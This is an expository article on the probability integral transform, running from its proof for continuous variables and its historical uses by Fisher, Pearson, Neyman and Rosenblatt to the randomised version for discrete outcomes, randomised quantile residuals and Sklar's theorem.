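# The probability integral transform and its randomised version for discrete variables

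## What is the probability integral transform, and why does it work for continuous variables?

The probability integral transform (PIT) converts an observed value into the probability that a distribution assigns to values at or below it. Suppose a forecast gives a 30 per cent probability that tomorrow's maximum temperature will be 18 °C or lower. If the maximum turns out to be 18 °C, its transform is 0.30. By a standard theorem, if the distribution is correct and the quantity is continuous, the transformed value is uniform, meaning that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Statisticians can therefore test a model of wind speeds and a model of share returns in the same way. If the transformed values cluster in part of the interval, that is evidence against the model.

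### Distributions, predictions and kinds of outcome

A random variable, written X, is a number that depends on chance, such as the time until the next bus. Its cumulative distribution function, or cdf, is the function

F(x) = P(X ≤ x),

the probability that X is at most x. It starts near 0 for very low x, never falls, and approaches 1 for very high x. The related quantity F(x−) is the probability that X is strictly below x, so F(x) − F(x−) is the probability of hitting the single value x. A variable is continuous when this difference is zero at every x, which means that the graph of F has no jumps. Most continuous variables in practice also have a density f, a curve whose area between two points is the probability of landing between them. F(x) is then the area under f to the left of x, and this is the integral in the transform's name.

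A variable U follows the uniform distribution on (0, 1) if P(U ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1. The chance that U lands in any stretch of the interval is the length of that stretch.

The quantile function reads the cdf backwards. Given a probability u, it returns the smallest x at which F has reached u:

F⁻(u) = the smallest x with F(x) ≥ u.

F⁻(0.5) is the median. The words "smallest" and "at least u" in the definition matter only when F jumps over the level u or is flat at it. For the flat case, *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) also defines an upper quantile, which for a continuous F is the largest x with F(x) = u. The lower and upper quantiles are equal wherever F is strictly increasing.

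A predictive distribution is the probability distribution that a model or forecaster assigns to an outcome before it is observed. For temperature, this means giving a probability for every range of temperatures, not just a single estimate such as "about 18 degrees". The predictive distribution usually changes from case to case, as Tuesday's forecast differs from Monday's, so the PIT of each outcome uses the cdf assigned to that outcome.

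Temperatures and waiting times are continuous, at least before rounding. Counts, such as the number of patients admitted in a day, take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ordinal outcomes are categories with a natural order (mild, moderate, severe), while nominal outcomes, such as blood groups, have none. Nominal outcomes have no cdf unless they are numbered arbitrarily, because the "at most" in the definition of F requires an order. Counts and ordinal outcomes have a cdf, but it rises in jumps, so the theorem doesn't hold for them. For a fair die, F(X) ≤ 0.4 only when the die shows 1 or 2, which has probability 1/3, whereas the theorem would give 0.4.

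### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that if X has a continuous cdf F, then F(X) is uniform on (0, 1).

F is the cdf of X. It is a fixed function, but X is random, so F(X) is a random number.

Suppose first that F rises strictly wherever it lies between 0 and 1. Pick any u in that interval. Since F is continuous and strictly rising, exactly one point has F(x) = u; call it q. Because F never falls, F(X) is at most u exactly when X is at most q. So

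P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ q) = F(q) = u,

and P(F(X) ≤ u) = u is the definition of a uniform variable. The last two steps contain the whole idea: q is the point below which X falls with probability u, so the event "the transform is at most u" must itself have probability u.

The unit exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times with an average of 1, makes a good numerical case. Its cdf is F(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for positive x. An observation of x = 0.5 has the PIT value 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393. How often does F(X) come out at 0.393 or less? Exactly when X ≤ 0.5, and the probability of that is again 0.393. The same bookkeeping works for whole intervals:

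| PIT value between | Waiting time between | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.223 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.223 and 0.511 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.511 and 0.916 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.916 and 1.609 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 1.609 and upwards | 0.2 |

Short waits are common, so the transform spreads the values near zero over a wide part of the unit interval. It compresses the rarer waits above 1.609 into the top fifth. The stretching at each point exactly matches the density of waits there, so the transformed values are uniformly distributed.

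A continuous cdf can also have flat stretches. For example, a delivery might come at a random time in either the first or the third hour of the day, each with probability one half. F rises to 0.5 during the first hour, stays at 0.5 throughout the second and rises to 1 during the third. At u = 0.5, the point q is no longer unique, because F(x) = 0.5 at every time x from one hour to two hours.

The proof still works if q is the largest x with F(x) = u, called the upper quantile. For a continuous F, at least one such x exists because F passes from near 0 to near 1 without skipping a level, and there is a largest one because F does not jump at the end of the flat stretch. If x ≤ q, then F(x) ≤ F(q) = u. If x > q, then F(x) > u, because F never decreases and q is the last point where it equals u. So F(X) ≤ u exactly when X ≤ q, and the equalities above still hold. In the delivery example, q is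 two hours and P(X ≤ 2) = 0.5. The flat stretch doesn't affect the result because X has zero probability of landing inside it.

The argument requires F to be continuous, because otherwise there may be no x with F(x) = u. *The Probability Integral Transform*, an appendix to a statistics text, shows that the weaker result P(F(X) ≤ u) ≤ u holds for every F, with or without jumps. For a fair die, for example, P(F(X) ≤ 0.4) is one third, which is less than 0.4.

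### Running the transform backwards

Two different results are called the converse. The easier one says that if U is a uniform random number, then F⁻(U) has the cdf F, for any cdf F. The proof in *The Probability Integral Transform* uses the fact that F⁻(u) ≤ x exactly when u ≤ F(x). Because U is uniform, the event U ≤ F(x) has probability F(x), and so does the equivalent event F⁻(U) ≤ x. The result also holds for discrete distributions, and simulation software relies on it. For example, to draw a unit exponential waiting time, a program draws U and returns −ln(1 − U), so U = 0.393 gives a wait of about 0.5.

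Model checking relies on the other result. The analyst has a model's cdf F and an outcome X whose true distribution is unknown, and wants to conclude that the model is right if F(X) is uniform. To see that this conclusion follows, suppose F(X) is uniform, and take any x.

If X ≤ x, then F(X) ≤ F(x), since F never falls. The event on the left therefore has at most the probability of the event on the right, and by uniformity

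P(X ≤ x) ≤ P(F(X) ≤ F(x)) = F(x).

In the other direction, if F(X) < F(x), then X must lie below x. Hence

P(X ≤ x) ≥ P(F(X) < F(x)) = F(x),

where the last equality again uses uniformity (a uniform variable hits any single value with probability zero, so "<" and "≤" come to the same). P(X ≤ x) is caught between F(x) and F(x), so X has the cdf F.

Together, the theorem and this converse show that a variable has a given continuous distribution F exactly when its PIT values are uniform. However, the converse applies only to a single model distribution F and to exact uniformity. When F differs from case to case, pooled PIT values can be uniform even though individual predictions are wrong.

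When the model is wrong, the density of the PIT value at u is g(x)/f(x), where f is the model's density, g is the true density, and x is the point where F(x) = u. Bera and Ghosh (2002), in *Neyman's Smooth Test and Its Applications in Econometrics*, note that this closely resembles a likelihood ratio, the factor by which an outcome is more probable under the true distribution than under the model. They illustrate it with a normal model centred on 0 and normal data centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. In that case about 98 per cent of the PIT values are above 0.5, and just over half are above 0.975, compared with 2.5 per cent under a correct model.

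### What the transform was first for: combining tests

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, made early use of the transform to combine the results of several independent significance tests. A significance test yields a p-value, which is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis of no real effect is true. If large values of a statistic T count as extreme and T has the continuous cdf F under the null hypothesis, then p = 1 − F(T), or one minus the PIT value of T. Under the null hypothesis, F(T) is uniform between 0 and 1, so p is too.

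In the 1932 edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher noted that several tests may each fall short of significance while their p-values, taken together, look lower than chance would usually make them. *The logic of the Fisher method to combine P-values* (2012) reprints the passage. Fisher's method starts with the product of the p-values. The product cannot itself serve as a p-value, because multiplying numbers below 1 gives a small number whether or not there is an effect. We therefore need the product's distribution under the null hypothesis, which we can derive in three steps using logarithms.

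The first step is the exponential example run backwards: if P is uniform, −ln P has the unit exponential distribution. Doubling it gives a variable with cdf 1 − e^(−x/2), which is also the cdf of the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. (The chi-squared distributions are a family that statisticians had already tabulated in Fisher's day, indexed by a number called the degrees of freedom.) Finally, a sum of independent chi-squared variables is again chi-squared, and the degrees of freedom add up. So for k independent p-values

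−2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

is chi-squared with 2k degrees of freedom if every null hypothesis is true.

If three studies have p-values of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12, none reaches the customary 0.05. The logarithms of these p-values are −2.303, −2.526 and −2.120, which sum to −6.949, so the statistic, minus twice that sum, is 13.9. A chi-squared variable with 6 degrees of freedom exceeds 13.9 with probability 0.031, which is the combined p-value. Using the raw product, 0.00096, as the p-value would overstate the evidence about thirtyfold. The combined result is still stronger evidence than any of the three studies alone.

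The result depends a good deal on how the p-values are pooled. In 1931 the statistician L. H. C. Tippett proposed using only the smallest p-value. In the same three studies the smallest is 0.08, and the chance that the smallest of three independent uniform numbers is 0.08 or less is 1 − 0.92³, or 0.22. Tippett's rule is good at detecting one strong result among several weak ones, while Fisher's adds up modest evidence from all the studies. Both require independent tests and p-values that are uniform under the null hypothesis. In a reply to a reader, *The logic of the Fisher method to combine P-values* warns against using p-values already adjusted for multiple testing, because the adjustment destroys their uniformity.

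### Karl Pearson, Neyman and the question of credit

Reference works often credit Fisher's 1932 edition with introducing the transform. The papers of the 1930s support this only in part.

Karl Pearson (1933), in *On a method of determining whether a sample of size n ...*, arrived at the same product of probabilities from a different problem, that of testing whether a sample could plausibly have come from a fully specified distribution (goodness of fit). According to Bera and Ghosh, Pearson was more explicit than Fisher about the first step. With y = F(x), a small change dx in x changes y by dy = f(x) dx. The probability that y lies in the interval dy is the probability that x lies in dx, which is also f(x) dx. Dividing this probability by dy gives the density of y, which is therefore 1.

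Pearson then used geometry. Two uniform numbers are the coordinates of a random point in the unit square, and the points whose coordinates have a product of at most λ fill the region under a hyperbola. For λ = 0.125, the region's area is 0.385, which is the p-value for a product of 0.125. With n observations, the square becomes an n-dimensional cube. Pearson calculated the region's volume with the incomplete gamma function, while Fisher had used chi-squared tables, and both methods give the same p-value.

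Karl Pearson's paper was already typeset when his son Egon, also a statistician, pointed out Section 21.1 of Fisher's book. Pearson added a closing note, which Bera and Ghosh reprint, conceding that Fisher's method "is essentially what I had thought to be novel". Fisher's priority on the combination of probabilities is therefore secure, but the statistic was called Pearson's Pλ for some decades before "Fisher's method" replaced that name.

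The idea behind the transform was in use before Fisher's 1932 passage. Tippett's rule of 1931 already depends on p-values being uniform, and Bera and Ghosh, following Egon Pearson, trace Fisher's own use of the idea to a 1930 article called "Inverse Probability". The 1932 passage gives the recipe for turning a probability into a chi-squared value, but no general statement about cdfs and no derivation. A fair reading is that Fisher's book made the uniformity of p-values into a working tool, and that a year later Karl Pearson was the first of these authors to use it to test whether a stated distribution fits the data, which is the transform's main use today.

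Pearson saw advantages in the product over the chi-squared test of fit, which Pearson had invented in 1900. The chi-squared test sorts observations into classes and compares the counts with their expected values, so it treats two observations in the same class as identical. The product uses the exact value of every observation, which helps most in small samples. The product of the values F(x) is small when the observations run low, and the product of the values 1 − F(x) is small when they run high, so the choice between them matters. In a second paper, of 1934, Pearson computed both and kept the smaller p-value. Owen (2009), in *Karl Pearson's Meta-Analysis Revisited*, notes that a modern statistician would double that p-value to correct for having tested twice. Owen also shows that the criticism in an influential 1954 paper rested on a misreading of a later summary of this proposal and was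 aimed at a test that Pearson had never suggested. As a result, the proposal stayed out of favour for about fifty years.

The two products detect PIT values that are too low or too high overall, but they miss values that bunch in the middle, so neither is a general check of uniformity. For example, twenty PIT values that are all almost exactly 0.5 are clearly not uniform. Fisher's statistic is then −40 ln 0.5 = 27.7 on 40 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.93, so the test would not reject uniformity.

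Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician then working in London, built a test in 1937 that closes this gap. Neyman argued that the transform removes the need for a separate theory of fit for each distribution: one replaces the original hypothesis by the hypothesis that the transformed values are uniform, which is true whenever the original is true and false whenever it is false. (This is the theorem and its converse in one sentence.) Neyman then wrote down what the density of the PIT values might look like if the model were slightly wrong:

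h(y) = c · exp(θ₁π₁(y) + θ₂π₂(y) + … + θₖπₖ(y)).

Here π₁, π₂ and so on are the normalised Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves on the unit interval. The first is a straight line, √12 (y − ½), the second a parabola, √5 (6(y − ½)² − ½), and each further one has an extra bend. The constant c makes the total probability 1. If every θ is zero, h is flat and the model is right. Small non-zero values give gentle, smooth departures from flatness, hence the name "smooth test". The test statistic is

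ψ² = (1/n) · [(Σ π₁(yᵢ))² + (Σ π₂(yᵢ))² + … + (Σ πₖ(yᵢ))²],

with each inner sum running over the n transformed observations. For large n it is chi-squared with k degrees of freedom if the model is right, and David (1939), in *On Neyman's smooth test for goodness of fit*, found the approximation valid from samples of 20 upwards.

When the smooth test with k = 2 is applied to the twenty values at 0.5, the straight line contributes nothing because it is zero there. The parabola equals −√5/2, and its sum over the twenty values, squared and divided by 20, is 25. A chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom exceeds 25 with probability of about four in a million, so the smooth test decisively rejects a set of values that the product test does not reject.

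Neyman had dedicated the paper to the memory of Karl Pearson, who died in 1936, but had overlooked both of Pearson's papers on the subject. Egon Pearson (1938) brought the three lines of work together in *The probability integral transformation for testing goodness of fit*, and Neyman added a note of regret. Egon Pearson's main point was that intuition formed on bell-shaped data is a poor guide to uniform data. Everyone has some sense of which values of a normal variable look suspicious, but a uniform variable has no tails, and no single value is more surprising than another. He concluded that one has to decide in advance which errors in the model to look for, and worked through cases with a wrong mean, standard deviation or shape. For example, whether the twenty values at 0.5 count as strong evidence against the model depends entirely on the choice of test.

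### Several variables at once: Rosenblatt's theorem

All of this assumed independent observations, but many data sets violate that assumption. For example, today's temperature helps predict tomorrow's. If we apply the same long-run cdf to each day's temperature, each PIT value is uniform on its own, but neighbouring values tend to be similar, so tests such as Fisher's or Neyman's no longer apply.

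In 1952 Murray Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, gave the remedy in a note of barely three pages. Let X₁, …, Xₖ have a joint density. Transform the first variable with its own cdf, and each later variable with its conditional cdf given the values of all the earlier ones:

Y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)
Y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂, given X₁ = x₁)
and so on up to
Yₖ = P(Xₖ ≤ xₖ, given X₁ = x₁, …, Xₖ₋₁ = xₖ₋₁).

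Then Y₁, …, Yₖ are uniform and independent of one another, however strongly the original variables depend on each other.

Rosenblatt's proof is a substitution in a multiple integral. Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, gives a shorter argument that uses only the theorem for one variable. For any fixed value of X₁, Y₂ is the PIT of X₂ under its conditional distribution given that value, so Y₂ is uniform. Because this distribution is the same for every value of X₁, Y₂ is independent of X₁, and therefore of Y₁, which is a function of X₁. The same reasoning applies to Y₃ given X₁ and X₂, and to each later variable given those before it.

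An example from the same paper shows what conditioning adds. Two measurements each have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9, so they should nearly always move together. The observed pair is (2, 0). Transformed separately, the measurements give 0.977 and 0.5, the first rather high and the second perfectly ordinary. Given a first value of 2, though, the second has an expected value of 1.8 and a standard deviation of only 0.44. The observed 0 lies more than four standard deviations below that, and its conditional PIT value is 0.000018. Only the conditional transform exposes how badly the pair fits the model. (The result depends on which measurement comes first, and k variables allow k! orders. For a series in time the calendar settles the matter.)

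Rosenblatt wanted to use the transformation for Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests in several dimensions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the model's cdf and the cdf of the sample, has the same null distribution for every continuous F in one dimension. In two or more dimensions, the null distribution depends on the model, so each model would need its own tables. After the transformation, the null hypothesis is a uniform distribution on a cube for every model, so one set of tables is enough. Rosenblatt credited the French probabilist Paul Lévy with related transformations in a 1937 book and mentioned two contemporaries who had considered the same one.

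### Judging a forecaster by forecasts and outcomes alone

Rosenblatt's formula for Y₂ can be read as the PIT of today's outcome under a forecast made knowing yesterday's outcome. A forecaster who issues a predictive distribution each evening for the next day therefore supplies the conditional cdfs that the theorem requires. If those forecasts are continuous and match the true conditional distributions given the past, the daily PIT values are independent and uniformly distributed.

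Computing PIT values requires only the distribution that the forecaster stated each day and the outcome that followed. It doesn't require the forecaster's joint distribution for the whole series. That would also include forecasts that were never issued, such as what the forecaster would have predicted for Wednesday if Tuesday had been wet, when it was in fact dry.

In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, the British statistician Philip Dawid (1984) built a general approach to statistics on this way of looking at prediction and called it prequential. He later explained in *Prequential Analysis* that the word combines "predictive" and "sequential". The method compares one-step-ahead forecasts with realised outcomes and never uses an observation in its own forecast. Without that restriction, a forecasting method would look better than it is, because it would be tested on data it had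 already used. A milder form of the same problem arises when an analyst estimates a model's parameters from the same data that go through the transform. The PIT values are then no longer exactly uniform.

Resin and colleagues formalise the principle, taken from Dawid's 1984 paper, that a criterion for good probability forecasts should depend only on the forecast F and the outcome Y. A physical simulation and an experienced forecaster's hunch are therefore judged the same if they issue the same distributions. The principle excludes criteria that also use background information, such as whether a medical forecast is equally reliable for men and women when the forecast itself does not reveal the patient's sex. Those criteria can be stricter, and there is an active literature on them. For continuous outcomes, the PIT satisfies Dawid's principle without modification, because F(Y) depends only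 on the forecast and the outcome. Resin and colleagues also allow the use of random numbers, without which the transform cannot be uniform for counts and categories.

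## How does randomisation extend the transform to discrete variables?

The theorem for continuous variables fails for discrete ones because their cdf jumps over most of the levels between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives a patient's next asthma attack a probability of 0.5 of being mild, 0.3 of being moderate and 0.2 of being severe. In that order the cdf is 0.5 at mild, 0.8 at moderate and 1 at severe, so F(X) can take only those three values. Even if the model is exactly right, the mean of F(X) is

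0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.69,

whereas a uniform variable has a mean of 0.5. An analyst who expected 0.5 would wrongly conclude that attacks were more severe than the model predicted, and more data would only make the analyst surer.

The excess of 0.19 comes from ties. Let X′ be a second, independent draw from the same distribution. The mean of F(X) is then the probability that X′ is at most X. The two draws are equal with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and otherwise X′ is equally likely to be below or above X, so the mean is 0.38 + 0.62/2 = 0.69. In general, the mean exceeds one half by half the probability of a tie. For a count with a hundred equally likely values, the excess is only 0.005, so the failure matters most for variables with a few broad categories. But Oertel (2013), in *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform*, points out that a single jump in F is enough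 to prevent exact uniformity, because if X takes some value with positive probability, so does F(X), whereas a uniform variable takes no single value with positive probability.

### Why combined tests on discrete data are too cautious

The error always goes in the same direction, because P(F(X) ≤ u) is at most u for every distribution. To prove this, fix u between 0 and 1 and let A be the set of points x with F(x) ≤ u. If A is empty, the probability is zero. Otherwise, since F never decreases, A consists of every point below some boundary q, either with or without q itself. If A includes q, X lands in A with probability F(q), which is at most u because q is in A. If A excludes q, the probability is F(q−), the limit of F(x) as x approaches q from below, which is at most u because all those values are. In the asthma example, P(F(X) ≤ 0.8) equals 0.8, but P(F(X) ≤ 0.79) is only 0.5.

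The same inequality holds for p-values, since the p-value P(T ≥ t) of an observed statistic t equals P(−T ≤ −t), the cdf of −T at −t. So under the null hypothesis the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most α, and for discrete data it is usually less than α.

Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, give an example equivalent to tossing a coin five times to test whether it is fair or lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Five heads give a p-value of 0.031 and four heads give 0.1875, with no possible p-value in between. A test at the 10 per cent level can therefore reject fairness only on five heads, so its actual error rate is 3.1 per cent.

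In a single test this reduces power somewhat, but in Fisher's method for combining p-values the shortfall accumulates. Under a true null hypothesis, a uniform p-value adds 2 on average to Fisher's statistic, while a p-value from five tosses adds only 1.31. With twenty such experiments on fair coins, the statistic averages 26.3. Significance at the 5 per cent level requires 55.8, from the chi-squared table with 40 degrees of freedom, which is almost four and a half standard deviations higher. The test should reject a true null hypothesis one time in twenty, but it would hardly ever do so. It would also miss real effects. If all the coins landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the statistic would average 39.7, about the same as the 40 expected from uniform p-values under the null hypothesis.

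### The randomised transform

The remedy is to draw a random number V, uniform on (0, 1), and use it to choose a point within the jump at the observed value:

U = F(X−) + V (F(X) − F(X−)).

This is the randomised PIT. If F does not jump at X, the bracket is zero and U is the ordinary F(X). For the asthma model, each category has an interval of its own:

| Outcome | Probability | F(x−) | F(x) | U lies between |
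|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Severe | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 and 1 |

A moderate attack with V = 0.4 gives U = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62.

The table shows why U is uniform. Each interval's width equals the probability of its category, and V spreads that probability evenly across the interval. The density of U is therefore 0.3/0.3 = 1 in the moderate interval, and it is also 1 in the other two. For example, U is at most 0.6 exactly when the attack is mild, or when it is moderate and V is at most one third. The probability of this is 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6, as required for a uniform variable.

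For an arbitrary distribution function F and any u between 0 and 1, let q = F⁻(u) be the smallest x with F(x) ≥ u. Then F(q−) ≤ u ≤ F(q). Oertel, following Ludger Rüschendorf, splits the argument into cases by the position of X relative to q.

- **X < q.** Here F(X) < u, because F first reaches u at q. U never exceeds F(X), so U is below u. The probability of this case is F(q−).
- **X = q.** If F jumps at q, then X hits q with probability F(q) − F(q−), and U ≤ u exactly when V ≤ (u − F(q−)) / (F(q) − F(q−)). Since V is independent of X, the two probabilities multiply to u − F(q−). If F does not jump at q, this case has probability zero, and u − F(q−) is zero as well.
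- **X > q.** Now U ≥ F(X−) ≥ F(q) ≥ u, so U could be at most u only by equalling it. Apart from the zero-probability event V = 0, that would require F to stay at u all the way from q to X, and X has zero probability of landing on such a flat stretch.

The total is F(q−) + (u − F(q−)) = u, so U is uniform.

The proof also holds for distributions that mix discrete and continuous parts, such as that of daily rainfall. Suppose a forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of a dry day and, if it rains, an exponential amount with a mean of 5 mm. F jumps from 0 to 0.6 at zero and then rises smoothly. On a dry day U is 0.6V, a random point between 0 and 0.6. On a day with 5 mm of rain, U is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 0.853, and V has no effect.

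### Recovering the outcome

The randomised PIT is useful because the outcome can still be recovered from it. In the asthma example, any U between 0.5 and 0.8 must have come from a moderate attack. Uniformity alone would not be enough, because an analyst could discard the outcome and report V, which is uniform whether the model is right or wrong.

In general, the quantile function returns the original observation: F⁻(U) = X with probability 1. One half of the proof is immediate. F⁻(U) is the smallest x with F(x) ≥ U, and F(X) ≥ U, so F⁻(U) is at most X. For it to be strictly less than X, some y below X would need F(y) ≥ U. But U is at least F(X−), which is at least F(y), so all three would have to be equal. F would then be flat from y up to X, and U would sit at the very bottom of any jump at X. If there is a jump, this requires V = 0. If there is none, X must have landed on a flat stretch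 of F. Both have probability zero. (There may be many flat stretches, but only countably many, so together they still have probability zero.)

Applying F⁻ to U returns the original value. This is stronger than the result behind random-number generation, in which F⁻ turns a uniform number into some new value with the cdf F. Faugeras and Rüschendorf (2016), in *Quantiles as Markov morphisms*, therefore describe the randomised cdf and the quantile function as genuine reciprocal transformations. *The PIT-trap*, a paper on regression models for discrete data, uses this property in a bootstrap that measures uncertainty by resampling values of U and converting them back into counts.

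The converse also holds for the randomised transform with a single fixed F: if U is uniform, then X has the cdf F. If X ≤ x, then U ≤ F(x), so P(X ≤ x) is at most F(x). If X > x, then U ≥ F(X−) ≥ F(x), so P(X > x) is at most 1 − F(x). The two probabilities add up to 1, so P(X ≤ x) must equal F(x).

### What V has to satisfy

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, require V to be uniform on the unit interval and independent of both the outcome and the information used to make the forecasts. With several observations, each also needs its own V. These conditions are easy to break by accident.

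V must be independent of the outcome. A programmer testing the method might simulate attacks from a uniform number W, calling an attack mild if W is below 0.5, moderate if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and severe otherwise. If the program restarts its random-number generator from the same seed before drawing V, then V = W. Mild attacks then have U = 0.5W, which is below 0.25, and moderate attacks have U = 0.5 + 0.3W, which is at least 0.65. No value of U falls between 0.25 and 0.65, even though the model is perfect.

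The transformed values can also fail to be uniform if V depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of staying dry is 50 per cent on half of all days and 90 per cent on the other half, and V falls below one half on the 50 per cent days and above it on the 90 per cent days. With dry days ranked below wet ones, the 50 per cent forecast gives values below 0.25 or between 0.5 and 0.75, while the 90 per cent forecast gives only values above 0.45. None of the pooled values fall between 0.25 and 0.45, even though V is uniform over all days together.

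Reusing one V for a whole data set is a subtler mistake, because each U is still uniform over repeated draws of V. But V is constant within the data set. If V is 0.4, every mild attack gives U = 0.2, every moderate one 0.62 and every severe one 0.88, so a histogram of a thousand values has three spikes. As the sample grows, the mean of U converges to 0.31 + 0.38V, which may be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.69. With a new V for each patient, it converges to 0.5. Sharing V also makes the values of U dependent. For repeated tosses of a fair coin, any two values are either identical or exactly 0.5 apart.

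The transform also extends to series. Faugeras and Rüschendorf state a general version of Rosenblatt's transformation in which the conditional cdfs may jump and each variable receives its own independent V. The resulting values are again uniform and independent. A forecaster who issues daily probabilities for "dry", "showers" and "heavy rain" can therefore be judged from forecasts and outcomes alone, just as a temperature forecaster can.

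### From randomised tests to a general transform

The device came out of work on significance tests. In 1950 several statisticians added random numbers to get exact results from discrete, or "discontinuous", distributions. W. L. Stevens used them to set limits on an unknown parameter, and Habiger and Rudra credit randomised testing to K. D. Tocher and Egon Pearson. Pearson (1950), in *On Questions Raised by the Combination of Tests Based on Discontinuous Distributions*, addressed the difficulty Fisher's method has with discrete data, twelve years after his paper on the transform for continuous data.

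The five coin tosses show how such a test works. The randomised p-value of an observed t is

P(T > t) + V · P(T = t),

which is one minus the randomised PIT, except that V and 1 − V have changed places. Since V and 1 − V have the same distribution, the p-value is exactly uniform under the null hypothesis. For four heads it is 0.031 + 0.156V, which is 0.1 or less when V is at most 0.44. A test at the 10 per cent level thus always rejects on five heads and rejects on four heads with probability 0.44. Its error rate is 0.031 + 0.44 × 0.156 = 0.1, exactly as intended.

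Few scientists would be happy to let a random number decide whether a drug works. Two analysts with identical data can reach opposite verdicts, and as Habiger and Rudra note, a repeated draw has zero probability of giving the same p-value. Their proposal reduces the role of chance. Four heads in five tosses can occur in five sequences, depending on which toss came up tails, and all five are equally strong evidence. The test can always reject on two of these sequences, never reject on two others, and reject with probability 0.2 on the fifth, so that only the fifth requires a random number. The error rate is still 10 per cent, and the power against the 80 per cent coin is still 0.508. The verdict now depends less on a draw, but it depends partly on an arbitrary ranking of sequences that do not differ as evidence.

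Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook *Mathematical Statistics* includes the transform. Later authors rediscovered or renamed it. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* lists three names for residuals based on the PIT or variants of it: "forecast distribution transformed residuals" from 1985, "randomized quantile residuals" from 1996 and "universal residuals" from 2007. The last name comes from a paper by A. E. Brockwell, which Gneiting and Ranjan credit with the randomised PIT. However, the work of 1950 and Ferguson's book came earlier, and Brockwell (2011) published a one-page acknowledgement of priority in the same journal as the original paper. Rüschendorf (2009), in *On the distributional transform, Sklar's theorem, and the empirical copula process*, named it the "distributional transform", the term probabilists now use.

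### Randomised quantile residuals

The objection to verdicts that depend on chance is much weaker when the purpose is to look at a whole data set. Dunn and Smyth (1996), in *Randomized Quantile Residuals*, applied the transform to regression models, which predict a response from other variables, called covariates. Analysts check such models by plotting residuals, which measure how far each observation lies from its prediction. When the response can take only a few values, the usual residuals fall on nearly parallel curves, one for each value, and these curves distract from everything else in the plot.

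Dunn and Smyth draw u uniformly between F(y−) and F(y), where y is the observed response and F its fitted cdf, and convert it to a normal scale:

r = Φ⁻¹(u).

Φ is the cdf of the standard normal distribution, so a fraction u of that distribution lies below r. If the model is right, the residuals are exactly standard normal, apart from the error in estimating the model's parameters. For the moderate asthma attack with u = 0.62, r is 0.31, and other draws of V could have given any value between 0 and 0.84.

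Dunn and Smyth convert the uniform u values to a normal scale because most people have practice in reading normal variation. The edges of the unit interval also create a spurious pattern in a plot and make it hard to tell a large residual from an outlier. For example, 0.99 and 0.99999 look the same on the uniform scale but become 2.3 and 4.3 on the normal scale.

In one example, they simulated 60 observations, each the number of successes in three trials. The log-odds of success followed a curve in the covariate, but the fitted model assumed a straight line. Deviance residuals, a standard kind based on each observation's contribution to the misfit, lay on four parallel curves, and little else was visible. The randomised residuals clearly showed the missing curvature. Once the model included a quadratic term, the randomised residuals scattered at random, while the deviance residuals still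 lay on prominent curves.

Another example used real data, a table that cross-classifies the occupations of fathers and sons into 14 groups each. Dunn and Smyth fitted a model for the counts in which sons were more likely to enter their father's occupation. The residuals showed more small counts than the model predicted, which they say no earlier analysis of the table had been able to show. The cells with the most negative residuals changed from one random draw to the next, but the excess of negative residuals remained. They answer the objection to randomisation in the same way, by recommending that analysts routinely plot four separate draws and ignore any pattern that does not appear in all four.

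The method resembles jittering, which adds a little noise to plotted points so that they don't overlap. In jittering, the analyst chooses how much noise to add to the response. The randomised transform instead adds noise on the probability scale, and the model's probability for the observed value sets its range. A value with probability 0.01 can move by at most 0.01, while one with probability 0.5 can land anywhere in an interval of length 0.5. With very few categories, much of a single residual's value therefore depends on chance, which is one reason for the versions without random numbers.

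### Sklar's theorem and dependence between discrete variables

Rüschendorf used the transform to give a short proof of a central theorem about several variables at once. A copula is the joint cdf of variables that are each uniform on (0, 1), so it describes how they depend on one another and nothing else. Abe Sklar's theorem of 1959 says that every joint cdf splits into the separate cdfs F₁, …, Fₙ of its variables and a copula C:

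P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₙ ≤ xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

The original proof for variables with jumps was long and technical. Rüschendorf's proof applies the randomised transform to each variable, with random numbers V₁, …, Vₙ that are independent of the data. The resulting U₁, …, Uₙ are each uniform, so their joint cdf is a copula, which is the C of the theorem. Since Xᵢ = Fᵢ⁻(Uᵢ) with probability 1, and Fᵢ⁻(u) ≤ x exactly when u ≤ Fᵢ(x), the event on the left of the equation is the same as U₁ ≤ F₁(x₁), …, Uₙ ≤ Fₙ(xₙ). By the definition of C, the probability of this event is the right-hand side. Oertel notes that D. S. Moore and M. C. Spruill had used the same idea in a 1975 paper on chi-squared tests of fit.

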